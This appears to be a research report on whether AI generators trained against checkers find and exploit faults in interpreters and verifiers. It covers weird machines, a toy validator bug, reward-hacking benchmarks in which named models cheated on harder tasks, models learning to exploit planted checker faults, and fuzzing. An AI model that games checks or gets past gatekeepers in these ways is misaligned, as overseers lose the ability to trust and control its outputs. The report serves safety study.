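# Whether optimizing generators find and use unintended interpreter behaviour

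## What the question means: generators, interpreters and weird machines

Several proposals for safe AI let a system act only through outputs that another program can check. The system writes something in a narrow format, such as a mathematical proof, a control plan or a program in a limited language, and the output takes effect only after the checking program accepts it. Checking an output is often far easier than producing it. A person who cannot explain how a neural network arrived at a plan may still be able to use a short program to verify that the plan obeys a rule.

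Such a scheme depends on the software that reads the format. If that software has faults, an output that meets every written rule may still have effects that the designers meant to exclude. Security researchers have long studied this problem, assuming that a hostile person writes the input. Here the writer may instead be an AI system that was trained to score highly and has no hostile intent. The question is whether such a system finds and uses these faults.

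Here, a *generator* is a program or model that produces outputs and is trained, evolved or filtered by a score. An *interpreter* is the software that gives an output its effect, such as a parser, language runtime, proof checker, simulator or scoring script. A *restricted format* is the limited language the generator must write in, and a *gatekeeper* is the program that accepts or rejects each output before it takes effect. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly the score selects among outputs, which depends on the number of tries and the strength of training.

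### Why confine a system to a checkable format

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a formal specification. The rule would also cover physical devices, so a DNA synthesiser or a drone would refuse to operate without a proof of safety. An AI system may write the code and the proof, but people control the proof checker. The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a verifier for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement.

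*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a wider family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may be a full proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Every output must pass the verifier before it reaches the world, regardless of how the system was built or whether anyone can interpret it. One of its examples is translating C programs into Rust, a safer language, where the verifier would have to establish that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks specified classes of security holes.

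The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, took up the idea in a programme that Dalrymple led at its launch. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the gatekeeper is itself an AI, built with help from advanced AI systems, that keeps other agents within agreed limits for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA's updated *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* says the agency originally sought a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers, but that its thinking has since changed. The programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, describes a shift toward application, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics.

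Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a system whose safety has not been proved is dangerous. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. They write that sufficiently powerful AI "may well find that way" and that a malicious one will exploit it. The theorem shows only that a violation is possible, and it does not apply when a proof exists but nobody has found it. Whether a system would find and exploit the violation is an empirical question about search and motive, and Tegmark and Omohundro assert an answer without testing it.

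Their own remedy is also incomplete. A proof is a guarantee only if the checker and the code beneath it are correct; engineers call this code the *trusted base*. Keeping it to a few hundred lines helps a good deal, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out. As a solution, they point to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for hardware with its own proofs, down to the sensors and memory chips.

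### The program as meant and the machine that runs it

In such cases, the attacker gains control of what is called a *weird machine*. According to *What are Weird Machines?*, a reading list hosted at Dartmouth College, the term goes back to a 2009 talk that described attacks as finding and programming an unplanned computer inside the target.

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces the practice behind the phrase "weird machine". In a classic attack of the 1990s, an over-long input overwrote the address a function was about to return to, diverting the program to instructions the attacker had sent. Attackers then realised that they didn't need to send instructions. With the right data in place, fragments of the target's existing code would run in an order the attacker chose, each serving as one instruction in an odd assembly language. Some of these instructions come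 from documented features. The C function printf, which formats text for output, accepts a rarely used format code that makes it write the number of characters printed so far to an address in memory. If a program lets a user supply the format string, that user can write a chosen number to a memory location the programmer didn't anticipate.

On this account, building an exploit means finding the structures through which input can change the target's internal state, reducing their effects to a few reliable operations, and combining those operations into a program. Bratus and colleagues treat a working exploit as a constructive proof that the system can perform a computation its owners believed it could not.

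In 2017 the security researcher Thomas Dullien gave the idea formal definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He models the program the programmer meant to write as an intended finite-state machine, which is a set of states with a rule that gives the next state for each input. Any real program can be described this way with enough states, because real computers have finite memory. The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, and writes software to make it emulate the intended machine. Dullien needs the intended machine to define a flaw, because calling some behaviour a bug means comparing it with what a bug-free version would have done.

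The real computer has vastly more possible states than the intended machine. Dullien sorts them into three kinds. A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine. A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended step, and the computer always goes on to reach the intended destination before producing any output, whatever further input it receives. Every other state is *weird*. Programming errors are probably the most common cause of weird states, but failing hardware or a program file corrupted on disk can also cause them.

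Once the computer is in a weird state, the program generally keeps running because it hasn't detected anything wrong. It applies steps written for sane states to the weird one, which usually produces another weird state. The *weird machine* is the resulting computing device, and its instructions are the inputs. A developer sees the code as the program and the input as data, but an attacker can treat the input as a program that drives the code and the contents of memory from one state to the next. Both descriptions are always accurate, but the second is harmless as long as inputs can reach only planned states. Nobody designed the weird machine's instruction set, so the attacker has to work out what each instruction does, and nobody knows in advance how many states the machine can reach.

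An *exploit* is a program for a weird machine that breaks a stated security property of the intended one. Dullien divides exploitation into set-up (choosing the sane state from which to start), instantiation (entering a weird state) and programming (sending the inputs that break the security property). The security property is an important part of this definition. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, a talk given while he was developing the theory, Dullien (2016) objects to the academic habit of demonstrating an attack's power by showing that it is Turing complete, that is, able in principle to carry out any computation, because one can easily design an intended machine that is Turing complete and violates nothing. He also distinguishes correctness from exploitability. Software is correct if no input alone can bring about a weird state, and unexploitable against a given attacker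 if every weird state the attacker can reach falls back harmlessly into a sane one. He demonstrates the difference with two implementations of the same small password store.

Bratus and colleagues use a broader definition than Dullien, since they count features as well as errors. The printf case suggests that the two definitions are closer than they look. The function did what its manual promised, but the program that called it was never meant to let strangers write to memory, so the computer entered a weird state relative to that program's intended machine. In this report, *unintended behaviour* covers both accounts and means a state or effect that an interpreter can reach although its designers meant to exclude it.

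### A toy language with one wrong bound

A very small language is enough to show the mechanism. A program is a list of numbered lines that can use eight memory cells, numbered 0 to 7. Each cell holds a whole number and starts at 0. The language has two instructions: `SET a n` puts the number n into cell a, and `ADD a b` adds the number in cell b to cell a. There are no jumps, so the interpreter runs each line once, from top to bottom, and then stops. Before a program runs, a validator rejects it if it mentions a cell outside the eight.

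The interpreter has to remember which line comes next, and it keeps that number in cell 8, directly after the program's own cells. At each step it reads cell 8, adds one to it, and carries out the line whose number it has just read. It stops when cell 8 points past the last line. Now suppose that the validator's author wrote "at most 8" where the rule called for "less than 8". The validator accepts this program:

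```
1  SET 0 1
2  ADD 1 0
3  SET 8 2
```

The first six steps go as follows.

| Step | Line carried out | Cell 0 after | Cell 1 after | Cell 8 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1: SET 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2: ADD 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3: SET 8 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2: ADD 1 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3: SET 8 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2: ADD 1 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Line 3 sends the interpreter back to line 2, and the program never ends. Cell 1 goes up by one every second step.

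The interpreter keeps running and carries out every line exactly as the manual describes, whereas a crash would stop it and an operator would probably notice. But the language now has an instruction its designers left out, and the program's author controls it. `SET 8 1` restarts the program from the top, and setting cell 8 to a large enough number ends the run early. `ADD 8 0` skips as many lines as the number in cell 0, so the path through the program can depend on the data, which is impossible in the intended language.

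Checks that assume the language has no jump can also fail. Suppose cell 1 sets how far a valve opens, and the gatekeeper must keep it at 100 or below. Since every program supposedly runs straight through, the gatekeeper can follow the three lines once, find that cell 1 ends at 1, and approve. That reasoning is valid for the intended language, but the real interpreter runs a different one, in which cell 1 passes 100 at step 202.

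In Dullien's vocabulary, the computer enters a weird state as soon as the validator accepts the program. The intended machine would have refused it, so it has no state in which a program containing `SET 8 2` is running. The three-line program is an exploit because it breaks the security property that every accepted program ends after as many steps as it has lines. This is true regardless of how much programs of this kind could compute. Only programs that mention cell 8 reach the fault, and the next section calculates how soon a blind search would write one.

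### Finding, using and unprompted use

People who say that a strong optimizer "will find the bugs" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

*Finding* means reaching unintended behaviour. A program that writes random lines in the toy language has found the fault if one of those lines mentions cell 8 and hangs the interpreter, even if nobody looks at the result. *Using* means turning the behaviour to a purpose, as when a program loops to push the valve past its limit. The purpose can be a person's, or it can be just the score. If an evolutionary search keeps whichever programs get the largest number into cell 1, the looping ones survive, and nothing in the process needs to represent that a fault exists. *Unprompted use* means using the behaviour when nobody asked the generator to look for faults.

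Using an unintended behaviour once it has been found can take a great deal of work or hardly any, and it is hard to judge from outside how much. Dullien recalls cases, including bugs in the mail server Sendmail and the web server Apache, in which many experts were convinced that attackers could not exploit a memory error until somebody did. So a fault that has so far only caused crashes may still be usable.

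Whether a generator was prompted is sometimes a matter of degree. Telling a language model to break into a test server is clearly a prompt, and so is designing a testing tool to reward inputs that cause crashes. A game-playing agent that earns points only for winning has not been prompted to look for flaws. Agents whose instructions hint at a shortcut, or whose training included a lot of security work, fall in between. For them, the exact wording of the task and what the score rewarded both matter.

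The distinction matters for gatekeepers. Tegmark and Omohundro assume a malicious system, or a system in malicious hands, and for that threat it is enough to know that capable generators can find and use faults on request. Unprompted use would also show that a well-meaning operator, who rewards a system for an ordinary task and never mentions security, may end up with outputs that get past the gate. The following sections sort their evidence by these three claims.

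### A faulty interpreter or a badly chosen goal

Many well-known stories of AI systems gaming their scores involve no fault in any interpreter. Suppose the score for a toy program is the highest number that cell 1 reaches, which an operator chose as a stand-in for useful work. The one-line program `SET 1 1000000` scores very well and does no useful work. The validator was right to accept it, and the interpreter ran it correctly. Fixing the bound on cell numbers would not affect it, so the operator would need to change the scoring rule. The looping program also scores well, given time, but only because the bound is wrong.

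Dullien's comparison with the intended machine gives us a test, which is to run the same output on an interpreter that does exactly what its designers meant. If the high score disappears, the interpreter was at fault; otherwise, somebody chose the goal badly. *Reward hacking*, the usual name for gaining score without doing the task, covers both cases, so we can learn little about weird machines from a count of reward hacks alone.

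Dalrymple and colleagues write that it is hard to specify what solving a complex task means without leaving a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended. A proxy that tracks the real aim in normal conditions can stop tracking it under optimization, an effect known as Goodhart's law. They therefore require a safety specification to be bounded, so that a system can satisfy it completely and the optimization pressure on the specification eases.

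That requirement helps the specification more than it helps the gate. If the forbidden effect still raises the generator's task score, optimization still favours getting past whatever blocks it. In the valve example, a cap of 100 is perfectly bounded, but a generator that scores higher for a wider opening would still gain by getting past it.

Some cases are hard to classify. Suppose a scoring script reads its result from a file that the generator can edit. By the definition used here, the edit is unintended behaviour of the interpreter, because the script's author surely meant the file to record test results and never meant the generator to fill it in. One could instead blame the goal, since the script does what its author wrote. Dullien remarks that developers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or does not exist. Anyone classifying a case then has to reconstruct the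 intended machine from what its designers would have ruled out if asked, and people can disagree in good faith about the answer.

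## Why strong selection should surface faults, and when it should not

The argument that strong selection should surface faults is mostly arithmetic and assumes nothing about what a generator wants. Suppose a generator makes many tries at a task and a gatekeeper accepts some of them. Each try has probability *g* of passing by solving the task and probability *e* of passing through a fault. The share of accepted outputs that passed through a fault is then *e*/(*e*+*g*).

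Take a fault that one try in 10,000 goes through, and let the task get harder.

| Chance that a try solves the task (*g*) | Average tries until something passes | Faulty share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 900 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9,100 | 91% |

The fault is equally rare in every row, and only the difficulty of the task changes. As the task gets harder, the share of the gate's acceptances that are wrong rises from one in a thousand to nine in ten.

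Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves an exact version for an operator who draws N outputs and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The probability of submitting a correct output is *g*/(*g*+*e*) times the probability that at least one output passes, 1−(1−*g*−*e*)^N. Drawing more outputs makes it likelier that something passes, but the probability of success never exceeds *g*/(*g*+*e*), which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. The proof assumes that outputs are independent once the task is fixed. His *e* also includes ordinary wrong answers that a weak check accepts, so the formula applies to weak checks as well as weird machines.

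An average success rate hides the hard tasks, where accepted outputs are most likely to be faulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. Iyengar's figures give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Suppose an operator runs each of 1,000 tasks until it produces an accepted output, with *g* at 1 in 10 for 900 tasks and 1 in 100,000 for the other 100. With the same fault, about 92 of the accepted outputs will be faulty, 91 of them from the 100 hard tasks. An operator who had tested the gate only on easy tasks would have seen almost none of these faulty outputs.

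The chance that a search reaches the fault at all is 1−(1−*e*)^*n* after *n* tries, where *e* is the chance that a single try passes by using it. If *e* is 1 in 10,000, that is 1% after 100 tries, about 10% after 1,000, 63% after 10,000 and 95% after 30,000. On an easy task, an operator who stops at the first accepted output makes about ten tries and will rarely meet the fault. But if a gatekeeper lets every passing output take effect, a million tries will let through about a hundred faulty ones, however easy the task is.

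Two benchmarks of language-model agents tested the prediction about hard tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), 13 models worked on standard and harder versions of tasks that offered the same exploits. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones, and no model's exploit rate fell. Two models that never cheated on the standard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder runs. Neither increase is statistically significant alone, but the pattern across all 13 models is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each with deliberate loopholes and five levels of difficulty. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. Both results agree with the formula in direction but don't confirm its numbers, since an agent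 that plans its moves doesn't make independent tries.

### Reaching the toy fault and making use of it

The toy language from the previous section shows that finding a fault can be very different from using it. Its validator wrongly allows writes to cell 8, where the interpreter stores its place in the program. Suppose a blind search generates programs at random, with each line equally likely to write to any of the nine cells the validator allows. A ten-line program then contains at least one write to cell 8 with probability 1−(8/9)^10, or about 69%, so the search finds this fault almost at once.

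A program could use the fault to push cell 1 past the gatekeeper's limit of 100, for example by putting a positive number in a spare cell, adding that cell to cell 1, and jumping back to line 1 or 2. If the search picks `SET` and `ADD` equally often and numbers evenly from 0 to 99, about one random three-line program in 380,000 has this form. Other loops would also work, so the true chance is higher, but working loops are still more than a thousand times rarer than three-line programs that merely write to cell 8, which make up 30% of the total. A security team that counted crashes and hangs would therefore call the fault common, even though the search might take a long time to produce a program that opens the valve too far.

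### Why training differs from filtering

Sorting a generator's outputs, as described so far, leaves the generator unchanged, whereas training changes it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with two people looking for a French speaker. A woman asks people to translate a phrase, and the first person who manages it does speak French. A man called Bob puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can say a particular sentence in French at the next corner. A passer-by who speaks no French gets ChatGPT to translate the sentence and collects the money. Bob's test carries no information about who speaks French, because people can prepare for it.

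The post concedes that filtering has limits. If 1% of candidate models are sound, and sound models are only twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being sound. This is the selection formula with a large *e*. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of what people want. It argues for deciding which measures to train on and which to hold back, since the ones held back determine how well anyone can evaluate the result.

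An idealised update rule shows how training affects the faulty share. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed a common method of training language models against a pass-or-fail checker, which samples a group of outputs for each task and shifts the model toward those that did better than the group average, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Mroueh assumes that each step finds the exact optimum, that step sizes are not clipped, and that the model can adjust its answers to each task independently. Under those assumptions, training multiplies the starting probability of every accepted output by one factor and every rejected output by a smaller one.

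Within a single task, then, training increases the total of *e* and *g* but does not change their ratio. If a generator starts with the rates in the bottom row of the table and is trained until it passes 99% of the time, its use of the fault rises from one in 10,000 tries to about 90% of them, and it truly solves the task in about 9% of tries.

Real models share their parameters across tasks, so practice on one task changes behaviour on others. A cruder rule shows how much this could add. The generator chooses behaviours in proportion to their weights, and a behaviour's weight is multiplied by 1.01 for every task on which it earns reward. If the fault is one trick that works on all 1,000 training tasks, while each true solution works only on its own task, a single pass multiplies each solution's weight by 1.01 and the trick's weight by about 21,000. On tasks with *g* at 1 in 10, the faulty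 share of accepted outputs rises from 0.1% to about 95%.

These assumptions favour the fault. True solutions also teach things that carry over to other tasks, and an algebra method that helped on all 1,000 tasks would gain as fast as the trick. The rule also assumes that training samples even the rarest behaviour often enough to reward it, but a trick that never comes up gains nothing. The push also weakens as success becomes common. In Mroueh's formulas, a lone accepted output in a group of four gets a push of 1.7, each of three accepted outputs gets 0.6, and if all four pass there is no push. Training may therefore never push a generator strongly toward the fault if it learns the intended method early, while a generator that keeps failing is pushed hardest toward whatever happens to pass.

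Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by planting faults in a checker. They trained small language models to add long decimal numbers, a task where the researchers could always compute the right answer. With an accurate checker, one model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker also accepted any output containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, because the model had learned to write something like Python code and invent the result, rather than just add the word to its usual working. When the accepted word was "Certainly", which the model could put in front of a correct solution, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Nobody asked these models to look for a fault, so the experiment shows unprompted use, though of a fault that the researchers had planted and made easy to find.

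Faults that a model can't trigger on purpose had much less effect. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept 20% of wrong answers at random, the same model still reached 84.0%. The untrained model was right about 21% of the time, so if its answers had been filtered with that checker, about 44% of those that passed would have been wrong. Random errors let wrong answers through a filter, but they don't steer training towards any particular habit, because no habit triggers them more often than another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out the theory for random errors. Learning depends on the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, and it goes in the correct direction as long as the difference is positive.

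In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and similarly concluded that an error's rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger it. Optimistic findings should be read with that in mind. For example, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped test results at random while training a model to write code. They state that these experiments do not cover persistent blind spots, so the findings do not cover weird machines, which are blind spots of this kind.

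### Formal results on reward hacking

The general theory starts from two scores, the true score that an operator wants to raise and the proxy that the generator is trained on. For a faulty interpreter, the proxy is the score the real interpreter gives, and the true score is the one the intended machine would have given. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of scores *hackable* if some policy A beats some policy B on the proxy while B beats A on the true score. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random.) Two tasks are enough for a faulty interpreter to meet this definition. Suppose policy A uses the fault on both tasks, so its proxy score is 2 and its true score is 0. Policy B solves one task and fails the other, so its proxy and true scores are both 1.

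Their main theorem shows how hard it is to avoid this. Average reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation, and this linearity leaves little room for harmless differences between the proxy and the true score. If the action probabilities can be adjusted slightly in every direction without leaving the set of available policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores rates them all equally. Ignoring bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of near-optimal policies. If the set of policies is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

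A restricted format with a length limit does not provide that finite set. It allows only finitely many outputs, but a language model samples from them, and the possible probability distributions over them form a set with volume. Limiting the number of outputs therefore does not make the proxy safe on its own, though the format can still help by removing outputs that reach a fault.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if some improvement on it could make things worse, but they write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition does not account for how likely a search is to find the bad policy, and they suggest that future work should weight hackability by this probability. The selection formula is a crude attempt to do this. They also say that, when they wrote, reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice.

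*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) proposed a definition closer to what operators fear. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must track the true score under some reference policy, and hacking occurs if the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true score than the reference policy. With the untrained model as the reference and the model at the end of training as a stand-in for the best policy, the "python" run counts as hacking because accuracy fell from about 21% to 0.6%. The "Certainly" run does not count, although its checker was just as wrong.

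*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises later results on what happens as selection gets stronger. In these results, the proxy equals the true score plus an error, and selection keeps a smaller and smaller top fraction. The effect depends on which of the two more often takes extreme values. If the true score does, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the true score. As extreme errors become more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful. The toy language has an extreme case of this. Suppose the score is the number in cell 1 after at most 1,000 steps. A ten-line program that follows the intended rules can score at most 50,688, by setting the cell to 99 and doubling it nine times. A three-line program that loops on the doubling passes that number within about 20 steps and keeps doubling, so only looping programs rank near the top.

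In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) distinguish two ways a generator can get past a gatekeeper. A generator facing a fixed evaluator shifts its effort toward whatever the evaluator measures, and the operator can respond by measuring more. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that a more capable generator might spend effort on outputs that are harder to evaluate, so that the same evaluator covers less. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that the gap between proxy and truth widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it assumes that the search can reach policies that exploit the gap.

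### Four conditions that decide the outcome

Whether strong selection surfaces a fault depends first on whether the generator can run the interpreter before anyone judges the result. An agent with a private copy can make 10,000 tries, submit one, and appear to the gatekeeper to have succeeded on its first attempt. If the chance *e* of hitting the fault on each try is 1 in 10,000, the agent has a 63% chance of having met it by then. Running the interpreter also shows the agent how it works. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models research tasks with a pass mark, without suggesting that they cheat, and examined 57 runs in which the agent cheated. It located the step where the cheating began in 51 of them, and the cheating often became visible while the agent was exploring the task and how it was scored.

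Partial credit can matter more than the number of tries. Random generation takes about 380,000 programs to produce the valve-opening loop in the toy language in one go. If the score rises as soon as the first two lines put something in cell 1, a search can keep those lines and vary only the third. It then needs about 420 tries for the first two lines and 900 for the jump, roughly 1,300 in all, because the tries add instead of multiplying. Fuzzers use the same effect when they work out a required value one byte at a time. Partial credit doesn't help find a fault that raises the score only once every piece is in place, or one whose individual pieces lower the score.

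A failed try may also end the search. If each try has a chance *e* of hitting the fault and a chance *c* of setting off an alarm that stops the generator, it reaches the fault before the alarm with probability *e*/(*e*+*c*), ignoring true solutions. When one try in 10,000 hits the fault and one in a hundred trips the alarm, that probability is about 1%. The alarm gives no protection if the generator can practise elsewhere. Heelan (2026) makes a related point in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, that today's models seem suited to problems they can solve offline, and less obviously to ones where a wrong action ends the search for good.

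Finally, the fault has to help the score. Most toy programs that write to cell 8 hang or skip a line, so a search for high scores would discard them along with other failures. Selection also won't favour a bug that corrupts an unscored log file, even if an attacker would value it. Egashira and colleagues found that the size of the benefit matters too. When their checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. Among the rarer three-word triggers they tried, those that tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer still during training, because the checker kept rewarding correct answers that didn't contain them. Selection pressure without a request to find faults is therefore a biased search, which can miss serious faults while concentrating on the few that affect the generator's reward.

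### Whether the chance can be too small to matter

The best objection is that *e* may be zero, or so small that no feasible search will reach the fault. A correct interpreter has no fault to exploit, however strong the selection. A real fault may appear only under a condition that random search cannot feasibly meet. A generator that has to guess one particular 64-bit number, with no partial credit, would need about 585 years to try every possible value at a billion guesses a second.

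In some cases, models did not learn to exploit a fault during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which coding tests wrongly passed some programs. The leaky tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of programs wrongly rewarded did not grow over 800 training steps. One of Egashira and colleagues' models, a version of Qwen2.5 already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the word "python" during training, and the planted fault had no effect on it.

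The objection is weaker for two reasons. First, the chance *e* depends on both the generator and the interpreter, and a generator's experience can raise it greatly. A model that has read about integer overflows does not try every 64-bit number with equal probability. Gupta and Joshi first trained models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance only stalled. Iyengar also confirms, on three programming benchmarks, that tests wrongly accept a larger fraction of bad programs when a stronger model writes them. Second, at least one theorem prover learned to use a fault in its proof checker.

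The other weakness is that "too small" must mean small relative to *g*. If a fault is a thousand times rarer than a true solution, it will account for about 0.1% of accepted outputs, and the objection holds. But on a task the generator can hardly solve, even a very rare fault can dominate, and testing is a poor way to rule one out. After 10,000 tries with no fault, the usual statistical upper bound on *e* is still about 3 in 10,000. If *g* is 1 in 100,000, a fault at that rate would make up 97% of what the gate lets through. To be confident that the faulty share is below 1%, a tester would need about 30 million clean tries, all from the same generator under the same pressure it will face in use, and would have to recognise any fault that appeared. A proof that the interpreter has no faults would make these tests unnecessary, provided it covers everything the generator can reach.

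## Fuzzing: what undirected and guided search finds in interpreters

Security engineers were counting the faults that generated inputs trigger long before anyone studied reward hacking in language models. They use *fuzzing*, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and checking for faults. Many of the programs they test are interpreters in the sense used here, such as JavaScript engines, PDF readers and image decoders, so their results show how readily a search finds unintended behaviour in software that people depend on.

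### The search loop

The simplest fuzzer feeds a program random inputs and carries nothing over from one run to the next. A *coverage-guided* fuzzer also records which parts of the target's code each input runs. It starts from a collection of example inputs, called the *corpus*, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick an input from the corpus and change it at random, for instance by overwriting a byte or joining two inputs together.
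2. Run the target program on the result.
3. If the program crashes or hangs, save the input as a fault report.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input reached, add it to the corpus. Otherwise, throw it away.

AFL, a widely used fuzzer, also keeps an input that takes a familiar branch of the code many more times than before (Böhme and Falk, 2020, *Fuzzing*). Its successor, AFL++, adds newly found inputs to the older ones and does not automatically replace them, according to its *Technical Details*. The fuzzer can therefore pursue several incompatible features of a format at once, which a search that kept only its best-scoring input could not do.

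Step 3 can miss errors, because a program in a weird state often keeps running, and the fuzzer would record a normal run. Engineers therefore usually fuzz a special build of the target. Böhme and Cadar (2020), in *Fuzzing*, explain that tools called *sanitizers* insert checks into the program that expose errors that would otherwise pass silently.

The feedback in step 4 greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a file must begin with four particular bytes, and a fault lies behind that check. Each byte has 256 possible values, so random guessing takes about 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, tries on average. At 1,000 runs a second, that is about 50 days. Now suppose the program checks one byte at a time, and each correct byte leads to a new piece of code. The fuzzer finds the right first byte within 256 tries and keeps it. It needs at most 256 more for each of the other three, so 1,024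 tries are enough, or about a second. This count assumes that the fuzzer works through the values in order and changes the right byte each time. A real fuzzer picks positions at random and needs more tries, but still far fewer than 4.3 billion.

Coverage is less helpful for the faulty toy language. Its interpreter runs the same code for `SET 8 2` as for `SET 7 2`, so a write to the forbidden cell adds no coverage. A fuzzer that counts repeated branches would keep a looping program, because the loop runs the same branches far more often than a short program should, and would report an endless loop as a hang. But a program that uses cell 8 to skip a line has the same coverage as a shorter program, so the fuzzer would discard it. The fuzzer would also never report that a valve had opened too far, because the search never checks the valve.

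### A format learned from feedback alone

Michał Zalewski, who created AFL, showed how much coverage feedback can help a search in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He gave AFL a text file containing only the word "hello" and had it test djpeg, a small program that reads JPEG images. A JPEG must begin with the bytes 0xff and 0xd8 (written in base 16), so djpeg rejected the file. Within about a millisecond, AFL had tried a version whose first byte was 0xff. djpeg rejected that too, but ran slightly different code, so AFL kept the file. AFL then completed the header by changing the second byte to 0xd8.

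Over several hundred generations and several hundred million runs, AFL assembled the other structures that a JPEG needs, such as compression tables. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, it produced its first valid image, a blank grey picture 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall. It then quickly made many others from that image. AFL had been given no information about images and had not been adjusted for djpeg, and Zalewski reports that it also produces valid GIF images and shell scripts. Gutmann (2016) was similarly surprised when he fuzzed his own code with a key file in PKCS #15 format. AFL turned the file into a valid keyring for the encryption program PGP, which uses a completely different format, although the keyring's contents were meaningless.

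These experiments show that a strict format gives little protection if it relies only on random strings rarely satisfying it. However, AFL found valid inputs in these experiments, not faults. It also had to observe the target from inside. A generator that learns only whether its output was accepted gets no feedback on partial progress. Even with a view of the code, the method fails if the target checks a long value in one step. If the program in the earlier example compared all four bytes as a single number, the fuzzer would be back to 4.3 billion guesses. For this reason, Zalewski did not expect AFL to invent PNG images or complex web pages from scratch.

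### When valid output gets in the way

Changing bytes at random works badly on complicated formats, because most changes break the file and the parser rejects it before running much of its code. The usual remedy is to generate inputs from a grammar, but somebody has to write the grammar by hand, and the PDF specification is over 1,300 pages long. In *Learn&Fuzz*, Godefroid, Peleg and Singh (2017) made what they call the first attempt to learn such a grammar with neural networks. They trained a small network to predict the next character in about 63,000 objects from 534 PDF files. They then used it to generate new objects, attached each to a real PDF file, and passed the result to the PDF parser in Microsoft's Edge browser.

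When the network made a random choice only after a space and otherwise wrote the most likely character, up to 97% of its files parsed without errors. Making a random choice at every character produced more files with errors, but together those files reached more of the parser's code. Godefroid and colleagues attribute the extra coverage to error-handling code, which files without errors hardly run.

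They then designed a method to serve both aims. When the network assigns the next character a probability above 90%, the method has a one in ten chance of replacing it with the character the network rates least likely. The parser then encounters an unexpected character in an otherwise well-formed file. They compared this method with more conventional ones on 30,000 files each.

| How the files were made | Distinct instructions run | Files without a parsing error |
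|---|---|---|
| Cautious network, then random byte changes | 563,930 | 37% |
| Real objects, then random byte changes | 564,195 | 44% |
| Looser network alone | 565,590 | 79% |
| Looser network, then random byte changes | 566,964 | 42% |
| Looser network, with unlikely characters where it is confident | 567,634 | 68% |

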